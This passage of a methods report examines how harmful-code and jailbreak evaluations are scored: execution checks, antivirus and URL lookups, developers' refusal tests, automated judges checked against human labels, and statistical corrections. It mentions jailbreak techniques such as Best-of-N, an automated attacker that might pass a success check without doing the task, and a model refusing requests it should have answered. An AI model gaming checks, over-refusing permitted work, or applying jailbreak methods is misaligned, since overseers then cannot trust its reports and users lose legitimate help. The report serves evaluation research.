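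Checking for a particular effect gives better evidence than checking that the code ended normally. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this in RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 tests that ask agents to carry out risky operations. Each test has its own script to check the outcome. If the request was to delete a sensitive file, for example, the script looks for the file afterwards. The result is a rejection, a failed attempt or a successful attack. *CIBER* (2026) also looks for effects such as deleted files and new processes. It restores the environment between tests; otherwise, a file deleted in one test could count as a success in the next.

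This method works when the evaluator knows in advance what to look for. A request for a whole malicious program is harder to score because two models can design the program in quite different ways, and Guo and colleagues did not try to apply the method to their malware-writing test. A confirmed effect also isn't always malicious. Several of RedCode-Exec's 25 scenarios involve code that is merely buggy, such as a poor random number generator, so its overall success rate mixes deliberate misuse with the accidental insecurity that a vulnerability evaluation measures.

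*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) asks models for code that uses up a computer's resources. The model can run the code in the AI provider's own environment. GPT-4.1 then reads the reply, the code and its output, and assigns one of six outcomes: refusal, safer alternative, question to the user, incorrect code, fulfilled request or timeout. The paper does not directly measure the load on the machine.

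Timeouts are the main difficulty. If a request is meant to tie up a computer, a timeout may mean that the code did exactly that, or that the provider stopped it before it could. Google documented a limit of 30 seconds, while Chua found no stated limit for OpenAI. The paper also gives its own cut-off as five minutes in one place and three in another. The choice of what to count changes the comparison completely:

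| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Fulfilled | 70.2% | 19.8% |
| Timed out | 12.2% | 65.1% |
| Fulfilled or timed out | 82.4% | 84.9% |

Of the seven models that Chua tested, o4-mini refused the most requests and also fulfilled the most, because other models more often asked questions, wrote incorrect code or timed out. It looks more than three times as dangerous as Gemini if only fulfilled requests count, but Gemini looks slightly worse if timeouts count too.

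"Fulfilled" is also weak evidence of harm, because Chua kept the requests within the normal limits of these environments to avoid damaging anything. A program that used a lot of memory but stayed within its allowance and then stopped may have done no more harm than an ordinary data analysis.

### Antivirus scans of generated code

Guo and colleagues tried an antivirus scan as well as a judge in RedCode-Gen, the malware-writing part of their benchmark. It has 160 requests, each of which describes a malicious Python function and asks the model to write it. GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 5 on how fully they implemented the description, and the researchers submitted the code to VirusTotal to see whether any vendor detected it. These are the results for five of the nine models, working as agents:

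| Model | Refused | Accuracy, according to the judge | Flagged on VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder | 1.3% | 79.4% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 72.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4 | 11.3% | 66.9% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The engines flagged at most nine of any model's 160 programs, or 5.6%. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that malware written by models was much less malicious than malware written by people. That may have been true of 2024's models, but the engines may also have failed to recognise malicious code in this form. Scanning human-written Python malware that was equally new to the engines would test this. If they missed most of that too, their failure to detect such code would explain the low figures better than a lack of malicious code in the models' programs.

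The judge's figures may be too high. The agents could see the judge's score and comments and revise their code, so they could tailor it to that judge. With this feedback, Mistral-7B's judged accuracy rose from 46.3% to 75.3%, while the number of its programs flagged on VirusTotal rose from one to two. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) reports that human reviewers found most of the judge-approved code they checked from the same benchmark fairly complete, but some answers were fragments or outlines.

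Suppose the judge was right that 79.4% of DeepSeekCoder's outputs were malicious, and that every flagged program was malicious. Then 78.5% of the programs with a clean scan would still be malicious, so a clean scan would lower the probability that a program is malicious by only about one percentage point.

### Whether the antivirus research applies

Most of the labelling studies in earlier sections examined finished software, either compiled Windows programs or packaged Android apps. A model usually returns source code, and often only part of a program. Some engines may not be able to process this code, and it lacks the packaging and disguise that led some engines to flag the Windows files.

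By analogy, vendors are likely to disagree about source code too, change their verdicts on it, and repeat one another's mistakes. But the thresholds that worked well on some Windows files, two to 15 flags, do not carry over. RedCode-Gen's programs rarely got even one flag, so nearly all of them would have counted as harmless at any threshold in that range.

Engines can sometimes detect malicious text. Add-on skills are mostly written instructions, and in the study by Koc and colleagues described earlier, VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that the registry classed as malicious. But the registry based that classification partly on VirusTotal's results, and vendors may already have seen some of those skills in use.

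"Checked with VirusTotal" can refer to an AI analysis as well as an engine scan. Saha and colleagues confirmed that their multi-file projects were malicious with VirusTotal's Code Insight, a feature that uses generative AI to analyse code and is closer to a judge's reading than to an engine scan.

An evaluator using antivirus engines could add two sets of control programs in the same language and format as the model's output. One set would be malicious, to show how much the engines miss, and the other would be harmless programs that do similar things, such as backup tools that encrypt files. If the engines flag half of the malicious controls and none of the harmless ones, a flag is good evidence of malware, but a clean scan is only weak evidence that a program is harmless. Compiling the code before scanning might help the engines, but the evaluator would need to compile the controls too,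 because packaging could affect the verdicts.

### Looking up known threats

Reading code doesn't always reveal whether it is harmful. The script that cost the ChatGPT user $2,500 sent data to a web address, as many ordinary programs do, and the harm depended on who controlled that address. Chen and colleagues test for this by extracting the web addresses from a model's code and submitting them to three detection services. They count the code as malicious if any service flags an address.

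AI models wrote the requests from the contents of known scam pages. In the first audit, four models answered more than 265,000 of them, and 4.24% of the programs contained a flagged address. The published test set has 1,377 requests, and all four models had produced such an address in response to each one. Young and Moody counted 1,559 requests in an earlier version. On the published set, seven newer models produced malicious code between 12.9% and 47.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe these as stress-test results, which do not show how often a developer would receive such code in normal work.

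A lookup takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it finds only what somebody has already reported. The detectors flagged some live scam sites that were missing from the public blocklists used to collect the original scam pages. After Chen and colleagues reported these sites, one blocklist added 62 of them. Until then, an evaluator relying on that blocklist alone would have passed any program containing those addresses. A scam address that no detector recognized would have passed all three checks. The method also looks only at the addresses in the code, so it would miss ransomware that never contacts a website.

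The rule can also flag innocent code, because it applies regardless of what the program does with the address. A program that warned users about a scam site would count as malicious if it included the site's address. Copying addresses from the requests doesn't seem to explain the results. Although 342 requests mention a scam site, six of the seven models produced malicious code less often on those requests than on the others.

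The comparison between models depends on how refusals are counted. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest overall rate, producing code with a scam address for 12.9% of requests, compared with 22.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5. But content filters had blocked Gemini's answer to 40% of the requests, against fewer than 2% for GPT-5. Among completed programs, the rates were 22.3% and 24.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The overall rate is the right one for estimating how often users receive a scam address, but the rate among completed programs is better for judging how safely a model writes code.

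General-purpose safety filters are a poor substitute for the lookup. Chen and colleagues ran two of them on 3,452 of the malicious outputs. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. The filters may be good at recognising openly harmful text, but catching these outputs required knowing that a plausible address belonged to a criminal.

### How developers score their own models

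Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.1 on malicious and permitted coding requests, described at the start of this report, scores only whether the model refuses or assists. This is enough to check whether a model follows a policy against helping, but it does not measure how much usable malware an attacker would get from the 9.7% of malicious runs in which Mythos 5.1 did not refuse.

A refusal rate on coding requests is also a poor guide to other kinds of misuse. In a separate test, Anthropic let the models operate a computer and gave them 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.8% of these, the most of the four models, although it had refused the fewest malicious coding requests. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7%.

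Testing a model on dual-use requests as well as malicious ones can show whether it refuses too often. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have answered.

Anthropic uses execution evidence when it tests the safeguards around a model. An automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the guarded model, and each task has a concrete goal in an isolated environment, in areas such as ransomware and data theft. An automated check then confirms whether the attacker achieved the goal. This is much closer to measuring usable harm than scoring code without running it. An AI attacker may find a way to pass the check without doing the task, so Anthropic uses a second grader to look for cheating. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to misuse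 as Fable 5.

Human testers produced results that were harder to score. One outside firm spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was a permitted repair of a software flaw and the other ten consisted of requests its policy also allowed. The firm never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Whether those ten count as failures depends on whether the evaluator scores the answers separately or in combination.

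On most of Anthropic's interfaces, when the safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. An evaluator testing the finished product has to decide whether that counts as a refusal. It would be safer to score the older model's answer, since that model might still help with a malicious request. The coding test avoids the problem by leaving out these extra safeguards.

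OpenAI's published results are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cybersecurity evaluation, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds that Astra complied with the other 8.5%, but the share of harmful answers could be lower. Astra's refusal rate is close to Mythos 5.1's 90.3% in Anthropic's coding test, but the companies used different requests, so the two figures can't be used to rank the models.

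OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, but it gives no figures for malicious code. According to Campus Technology, the general release will review code for security flaws and patch them, but will refuse to write a demonstration exploit. OpenAI can also make the model stricter about dual-use requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. Outside evaluators could therefore get different refusal rates from the same model depending on whether their account is flagged, and they should report which kind they used.

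## Testing the automated judge against human labels

Researchers test an automated judge by having people label a sample of the responses it has scored, then counting the judge's false positives and false negatives. They usually stratify the sample by drawing a set number of responses from each group they care about, such as each model, type of harm or attack. They can then calculate error rates for each group as well as overall.

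### Three judges and 300 answers about malware

Li and colleagues ran one of the few checks on harmful code, for MalwareBench. Three experts labelled 300 responses, recording whether the model had refused and, if not, how far it had gone. Level 1 was incoherent or irrelevant, and level 2 gave a basic idea without code. Level 3 added detailed steps and some brief, flawed code, and level 4 included well-developed code that did what the request asked. Three AI judges then graded the same responses:

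| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on whether the model refused | 89.7% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| Agreed on the level, with 1–2 and 3–4 merged | 80.3% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Agreed on the exact level | 67.7% | 53.0% | 40.3% |
| Answers mistaken for refusals | 22 | 74 | 9 |
| Refusals mistaken for answers | 9 | 4 | 30 |

Young and Moody cite GPT-4o's 80.3% in their review. This figure combines levels 3 and 4, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o can tell a complete malicious program from a short, broken one. When the levels had to match exactly, even the best judge differed from the experts on about a third of the responses.

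Li and colleagues do not define the measure in the top row. It appears to be agreement about refusals, because it and the two reported error rates add up to 100% in each column. If so, the error rates are shares of all 300 responses, and GPT-4o's false negative rate of 7.33% is 22 responses out of 300. The usual calculation would divide the 22 by the number of responses in which the tested model had actually answered. If it answered in half of the 300, GPT-4o missed about 15% of those answers.

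GPT-4o-mini mostly mislabeled answers as refusals, while Llama mostly did the reverse. This helps explain the large gap between the average refusal rates they produced on the full benchmark.

The sample was too small for a useful breakdown by model. Even if Li and colleagues had spread the 300 responses evenly over the 29 models they tested, each model would have had only about ten.

### Checking 600 jailbreak attempts

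Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, carried out a more detailed check for the research organisation FAR.AI. Their leaderboard compares how well leading models resist jailbreaks on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gives each response three scores: how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contains. A response counts as a success only if it passes on all three. The researchers tested the judge as follows:

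1. They drew 400 responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about half of which the judge had called successful, covering all five types of harm. They drew another 200 at random from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which jailbreaks rarely defeated.
2. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled the same ten examples, discussed their disagreements and refined the instructions.
3. One person labelled each of the 600 responses. A second person labelled a fifth of them, and kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.80.
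4. Reviewers relabelled all 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeller had disagreed, without seeing either verdict.

These were the final results:

| Type of harm | Failed attempts called successful | Successful attempts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0 of 92 (0.0%) | 5 of 44 (11.4%) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 8 of 42 (19.0%) |
| Biological | 0 of 20 (0.0%) | 20 of 60 (33.3%) |
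| Explosives | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 14 of 52 (26.9%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 (2.2%) | 11 of 48 (22.9%) |
| All | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |

The judge did best on cyber requests, where it missed 11.4% of the 44 successes (95% confidence interval 5% to 24%). That figure does not measure how often the judge misses working malware. Probably few of the 44 successes involved writing malware, since it is only one of six cyber topics in one of the two sets of requests. The labellers also looked for specific, usable guidance and did not check whether it was accurate.

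Before the second look, the false positive rate was 2.9% and the miss rate was 28.5%. The reviewers overturned 18 of the 84 labels that the judge had disagreed with, so about a fifth of the judge's apparent mistakes were probably the labeller's. Nobody rechecked the 516 responses on which the judge and the labeller had agreed, so the reviewers could clear the judge of mistakes but couldn't find any that the labeller had also made. If both were wrong on 2% of those 516, the judge made about ten errors in addition to the 66 in the table.

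### Why the sampling method affects the miss rate

Timm and colleagues chose the Grok and Gemini responses partly by the judge's own verdicts. This is a sensible way to find enough successes, but it affects the miss rate. The judge had called 194 of those 400 responses successful, and people agreed on 188 of them (97%). It had called the other 206 unsuccessful, but people found 58 successes among them (28%). For a whole evaluation, the miss rate is

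miss rate = (U × u) / (F × f + U × u)

where F is the number of responses that the judge calls successful and U is the number that it calls unsuccessful. The shares of each group that people would call successful are f and u.

The published miss rate of 23.6% applies when F and U are about equal, as they were in the sample. If the judge called only 20% of all attempts on these two models successful, and the sampled responses were typical of their groups, then out of 1,000 attempts it would correctly identify about 194 successes and miss about 225, a miss rate of 54%. An evaluator who stratifies the sample by the judge's verdict needs to weight the results by how common each verdict was in the full evaluation. Timm and colleagues report the rate without this weighting.

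The miss rates for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were similar, at 23.0% and 24.7%. For GPT-5.5, the first labels included five successes, and the judge had missed them all. The reviewers overturned all five labels, leaving no successes from which to calculate a miss rate. Opus 4.7 had no successes even in the first labels. Finding no successes in 100 random responses suggests that fewer than about 4% of attempts on each model succeeded, but it doesn't show whether the judge would recognise a success.

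Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not affect comparisons between models, because its error rates are similar across them. The evidence for similar miss rates comes from only two models. The leaderboard's main results also cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, none of which was in the labelled sample.

### Much higher error rates on other material

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons is an industry and academic group that publishes AI benchmarks. This benchmark's judge, which combines several AI models, flagged 37.9% of safe responses as violations and missed 16.4% of real violations. The benchmark covers eleven types of hazard, including violent crime, hate and privacy, but none is specifically about malicious code.

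The researchers measured these rates on 859 responses labelled by people. Nine people rated an initial 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict. The rest had one labeller each. The researchers also used these labels to choose among candidate judges, so the chosen judge may do somewhat worse on new responses of the same kind.

However, the judge's 37.9% false positive rate on the labelled responses cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. If it did, the judge would have flagged at least that share of the benchmark's responses, even if all of them were safe. It flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks, so it must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals.

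Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) reported even worse performance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges from earlier research did only slightly better than chance on average. Accuracy also depended on the combination of model and attack. For plain requests, one judge was right on 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's.

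The choice of responses probably explains much of this result. To save money, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had classified as harmful. People considered 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the set, and other judges are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Their near-chance accuracy is good evidence that they cannot reliably correct StrongREJECT, but not that they would do as badly on a random sample of responses. The study also cannot show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had classified as safe.

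Schwinn and colleagues also tested whether agreement between judges is a sign that they are right. For some types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. Adding more judges may therefore not help, just as adding antivirus engines may not help if they copy one another.

### Different judges on the same responses

Comparing judges on the same labelled responses removes differences between samples. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, did this with 596 responses, each labelled by three people. One judge was a classifier trained specifically to score responses for HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark. The other three were small general-purpose language models with instructions to act as judges. The error rates below are calculated from Gao's figures:

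| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 1% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 1% | 94% |

People called about 45% of the responses successful, while the automated judges called between 3% and 53% successful. Precision alone can mislead, since Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision but missed more than four-fifths of the responses that people called successful. Accuracy can mislead too, since Qwen2.5-3B agreed with the human labels on 57% of the responses, but a judge that called every response unsuccessful would have agreed on 55%.

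Gao also found that framing alone could reverse verdicts on harmful responses, much more often for the three language models than for the classifier.

Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over language models as judges, but this comparison is too weak to support a general rule. The 596 responses came from a set built to validate the HarmBench classifier, which may have given that classifier an advantage. Gao did not tune the instructions for the language models and tested no large commercial ones. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) does support the finding that small models miss many successes. Every judge it tested with 7 to 9 billion parameters under-reported compliance with harmful requests, and one reported a rate of 0.0% on a set where people and larger judges had found substantial compliance.

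*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of human labels. HarmBench used its own classifier. The other five used the same language model, so differences among them came mainly from their procedures. JADES, which divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse.

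A different team created each set, and each team also proposed one of the six methods. A method might therefore do well on its own creators' labels because both reflect the same idea of success. JADES's lead is more convincing because it also came first on the set that accompanied a rival method, JailMeter.

The two sets differ in an important way. JailbreakQR includes refusals, while JailMeter-Eva leaves them out to concentrate on ambiguous responses. These are the results for JADES, with the approximate figures calculated from those that Mu reports:

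| | JailbreakQR | JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 400 | 330 |
| Successful, according to people | About 53% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Successes missed | About 9% | About 8% |
| F1 | 92.5% | 89.3% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score. Mu takes the lower F1 scores on JailMeter-Eva as a sign that non-refusals are harder to judge. This does not fit the results for JADES, which had lower false positive and false negative rates on that set. Its F1 fell because successes were rarer, which lowers precision. Error rates are therefore better than F1 for comparing a judge across sets.

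### Definitions, human disagreement and tuning

The studies also define success differently. Timm and colleagues counted a response as successful only if it was relevant to the request and gave specific, usable guidance. Under the MLCommons standard, a response to most types of hazard is a violation if it gives usable help or treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, so an answer that approves of a crime without helping anyone commit it would count. Schwinn and colleagues labelled responses by whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code that would not run could count as harmful. A judge that accurately applies one of these definitions would appear to make many mistakes when compared with labels based on another.

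Disagreement between people also limits how well a judge can score. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested a judge of accidental security flaws, not malicious code, against two software engineering experts who each labelled the same 50 programs. The experts agreed on only 66% of them, mainly because one was stricter and called 17 programs secure, while the other called 30 secure. The judge agreed with one expert on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. On the 33 programs where the experts agreed, it matched them 85% of the time. The judge's apparent error rate therefore ranges from 15% to 28%, depending on whose labels are the reference and whether the researchers include disputed programs.

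Researchers also choose which errors to avoid. MLCommons tuned its judge to miss few violations, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to increase false positives. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead prioritized avoiding false positives in its research on jailbreak attacks, which matters when the aim is to show that an attack works. Of the judges tested on 100 pairs of prompts and responses, GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but the research used Llama Guard, partly because it had the lowest false positive rate. FAR.AI requires a response to pass on three scores, which has a similar effect because each added condition can remove false positives but can also make the judge miss a success.

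The published rates therefore do not show whether FAR.AI's judge is better than MLCommons'. To find out, researchers would need to run both judges on the same responses, labeled using one definition.

### What a small sample leaves unknown

If a judge's true miss rate is about 10%, an evaluator needs human labels for roughly 140 successful responses to estimate it to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. If only 5% of attempts succeed, getting that many from a random sample would require labeling about 2,800 responses. Stratifying by the judge's verdict reduces the number of labels needed, as long as the evaluator also labels enough of the responses that the judge marked unsuccessful. Separate estimates for several models or attacks would need about 140 successful responses for each.

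Counting responses can overstate the evidence, just as counting reworded requests in a prompt corpus can. MLCommons' 859 labelled responses came from only 15 original requests, which researchers combined with ten attacks and gave to 12 models, so the judge's errors on them may not be typical of other requests. The labelled set also did not include two attacks that MLCommons later added to the benchmark, so the judge's error rates on those attacks are unknown.

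A judge can match the human labellers' overall rate exactly by coincidence. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a judge checked 192 records of coding agents at work to see whether the agent had warned the user about malicious behaviour. The judge and the human labellers each counted 20 warnings (10.42%), but the judge missed three real warnings and counted three in records that had none. The paper calls the judge an "unbiased and highly reliable estimator" of the overall rate, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from 20 warnings when the judge missed 15% of them. The errors cancelled out in this sample, but they probably would not for an agent that gave warnings much more or less often.

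A new evaluation of harmful code therefore needs its own labelled sample, with responses from the models and attacks it covers, rather than an error rate borrowed from one of these studies. MalwareBench's check is the closest match, but newer models have since replaced the judges it used, and the Leaderboard's cyber sample contained only 44 successes. The new sample should include code that looks malicious but does not work, and legitimate security tools that a judge might mistake for malware.

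## Working out how label errors change jailbreak success rates

A judge lowers the reported success rate when it misses real successes and raises it when it counts failed attempts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeed, so the true success rate is 10%. The judge for FAR.AI's leaderboard had a recall of 76.4% and a false positive rate of 2.3% on its labelled sample. At those rates, it would catch about 76 of the 100 successes and wrongly count about 21 of the 900 failures as successes, for a measured success rate of about 10%. MLCommons' judge had a recall of 83.6% and a false positive rate of 37.9%. It would catch about 84 successes and wrongly count about 341 failures, for a measured success rate of about 42%.

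| True rate | Reported with MLCommons' error rates | Reported with the Leaderboard's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 2% |
| 10% | 42% | 10% |
| 50% | 61% | 39% |
| 90% | 79% | 69% |

These figures are illustrations and do not estimate the true rate on either benchmark. As the previous section explained, MLCommons' false positive rate cannot hold across its whole benchmark, and the Leaderboard's miss rate depends on how the researchers chose their sample.

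The Leaderboard's judge is nearly right at a true rate of 10% because its two kinds of error happen to cancel. They cancel exactly when

true rate = false positive rate / (false positive rate + miss rate)

which is about 9% for the Leaderboard's judge and 70% for MLCommons'. Below that point a judge reports too many successes, and above it too few. Comparing rates from two different judges can therefore be very misleading. A model with a true rate of 10% would score 42% with MLCommons' error rates, while a model with a true rate of 50% would score 39% with the Leaderboard's.

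If a judge has the same error rates on two models, it ranks them correctly but makes their jailbreak success rates look closer than they are. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. J is 0.46 for MLCommons' judge and 0.74 for the Leaderboard's, so a true gap of 40 points would appear as about 18 points with the first judge and 30 with the second.

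Missed successes matter more when a result depends on a high threshold. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak "universal" if the judge scores it as successful on more than 75% of the requests in at least one type of harm. In the labelled sample, their judge detected only two-thirds of the successes on biological requests. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and would not count as universal. For cyber requests, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 85% to reach the 75% threshold.

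Timm and colleagues found ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so the judge cannot miss that many successes for every jailbreak. The judge may be better at recognising the clear successes that a strong jailbreak produces. The Leaderboard probably still undercounts universal jailbreaks.

### Running the formula backwards

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

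true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using the same correction for AI judges, with a confidence interval.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, the test had a recall of 94.1% and a false positive rate of 3.1%. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. However, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes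 from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

Jailbreak evaluations have the same weakness when success is rare, because most of the attempts are failures that the judge could wrongly count. Take the illustration in which MLCommons' judge reports 42%. The corrected answer depends heavily on the false positive rate that the evaluator assumes:

| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected success rate |
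|---|---|
| 33% | 19% |
| 35% | 15% |
| 37.9% | 10% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 43% | −1% |

If about half of MLCommons' 859 labelled responses were safe, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate would run from roughly 33% to 43%. The corrected success rate would be steadier with the Leaderboard's judge, whose false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 4.4%. That range would move a corrected rate of 10% only between about 7% and 11%.

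The correction divides by Youden's J, so it magnifies errors more when the judge is poor. If a judge flags the same share of failed jailbreaks as of successful ones, J is zero and the correction is undefined. Edwards and colleagues point out that the reported rate would then be the same whatever the true rate was.

The correction can also produce impossible success rates. MLCommons' judge flagged 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks in the full benchmark. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the labelled sample gives −42%. According to Edwards and colleagues, a result below 0% or above 100% can mean that the error rates are wrong or do not apply to the main study. Rounding a negative result up to zero would hide this possible problem.

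A reported rate of 0% is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that carry out transactions, argues that the figure is uninformative about the true rate without independent human labels, because the judge might be unable to recognise a success. If the judge's recall has been measured, an evaluator can at least set an upper limit on the true rate. For example, if a judge catches 20% of successes and flags none of 300 independent attempts, the true rate is probably below 5%.

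### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people agree are successful. It removes false positives but cannot restore missed successes. The definition of precision in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* shows why, since it implies that

reported rate × precision = recall × true rate

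The result therefore falls short of the true rate unless the judge catches every success. Using the same illustrative error rates:

| Judge | True rate | Reported | Precision | Reported × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | 10% | 42% | 20% | 8% |
| MLCommons | 50% | 61% | 69% | 42% |
| Leaderboard | 10% | 10% | 79% | 8% |
| Leaderboard | 50% | 39% | 97% | 38% |

The correction makes the estimate much better in the top row, where false positives are the main problem. It makes the estimate slightly worse in the bottom row, because nearly all of the judge's errors there are missed successes.

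An evaluator also cannot safely reuse a precision figure on responses with a different true rate. Suppose MLCommons' judge has a precision of 69% on a sample with a true rate of 50%. If the reported rate on another set of responses is 42% and the true rate is 10%, multiplying 42% by 69% gives an estimate of 29%.

Correcting for precision can change which attack looks strongest. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues compared reported and corrected success rates for several attacks on a small model. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the response a judge rates most harmful. It had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after.

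This is good evidence that false positives inflated Best-of-N's lead, but the corrected ranking may also be wrong, because the study could not measure how many successes the judge missed. If the judge missed more successes for Best-of-N than for the other jailbreaks, the ranking could change again.

The correction also assumes that each request has only one flagged response. When an attack produces several, it is more likely that at least one is a real success. Across all the attacks in the study, people agreed with about 22% of the flags. If each flag on a request had an independent 22% chance of being right, five flags would give a 71% chance of at least one real success. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the judge keeps making the same mistake on the same request.

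They also offer a set of the 41 harmful behaviours, out of 100, that were judged most reliably. Using only these raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70%. The resulting success rate is more trustworthy, but it covers only the easier cases, as it does when disputed programs are left out.

### False successes accumulate over repeated attempts

Many evaluations count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds, which gives the judge several chances to make a false positive. If f is the judge's false positive rate and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts is

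1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

At the Leaderboard's false positive rate of 2.3%, ten failed attempts have a 21% chance of producing at least one false success, and fifty have a 69% chance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for a judge with a 1% false positive rate. With fifty attempts per request, that judge would count 39.5% of requests as broken even if no attempt had worked.

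Real errors are probably not independent. If some feature of a request always misleads the judge, repeating the request adds few new mistakes. In the extreme case, where the judge is wrong on every attempt at 2.3% of requests and right on all the others, the share of requests with at least one error stays at 2.3% however many attempts there are. With fifty attempts, that share could therefore be anywhere from 2.3% to 69%, and only human labels can narrow that range.

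Missed successes matter less with more attempts per request, because the judge has to flag only one for the request to count as a success. If its errors are independent, a judge that misses 23.6% of successes would miss all three of three successes only about 1% of the time. The same judge can therefore report too few successes with one attempt per request and too many with fifty. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects responses, as well as the judge's verdicts on single responses.

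They also tested repetition directly. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older model, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of three scoring methods found a success. With 100 responses per request, the methods disagreed widely:

| Scoring method | Requests counted as broken |
|---|---|
| No known refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
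| Qwen3 judge that rates specificity and persuasiveness | 50% |
| One researcher's informal reading | 42% |

Some of the responses that passed the first check were incoherent. The informal reading suggests that many of the new successes were still real, so repetition seems to have exposed actual failures of the model as well as mistakes by the scorers. The reading used no fixed criteria, though, and cannot replace proper reference labels.

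### When two rates can be compared

Suppose one attack succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two conditions must hold before anyone concludes that the first attack is better.

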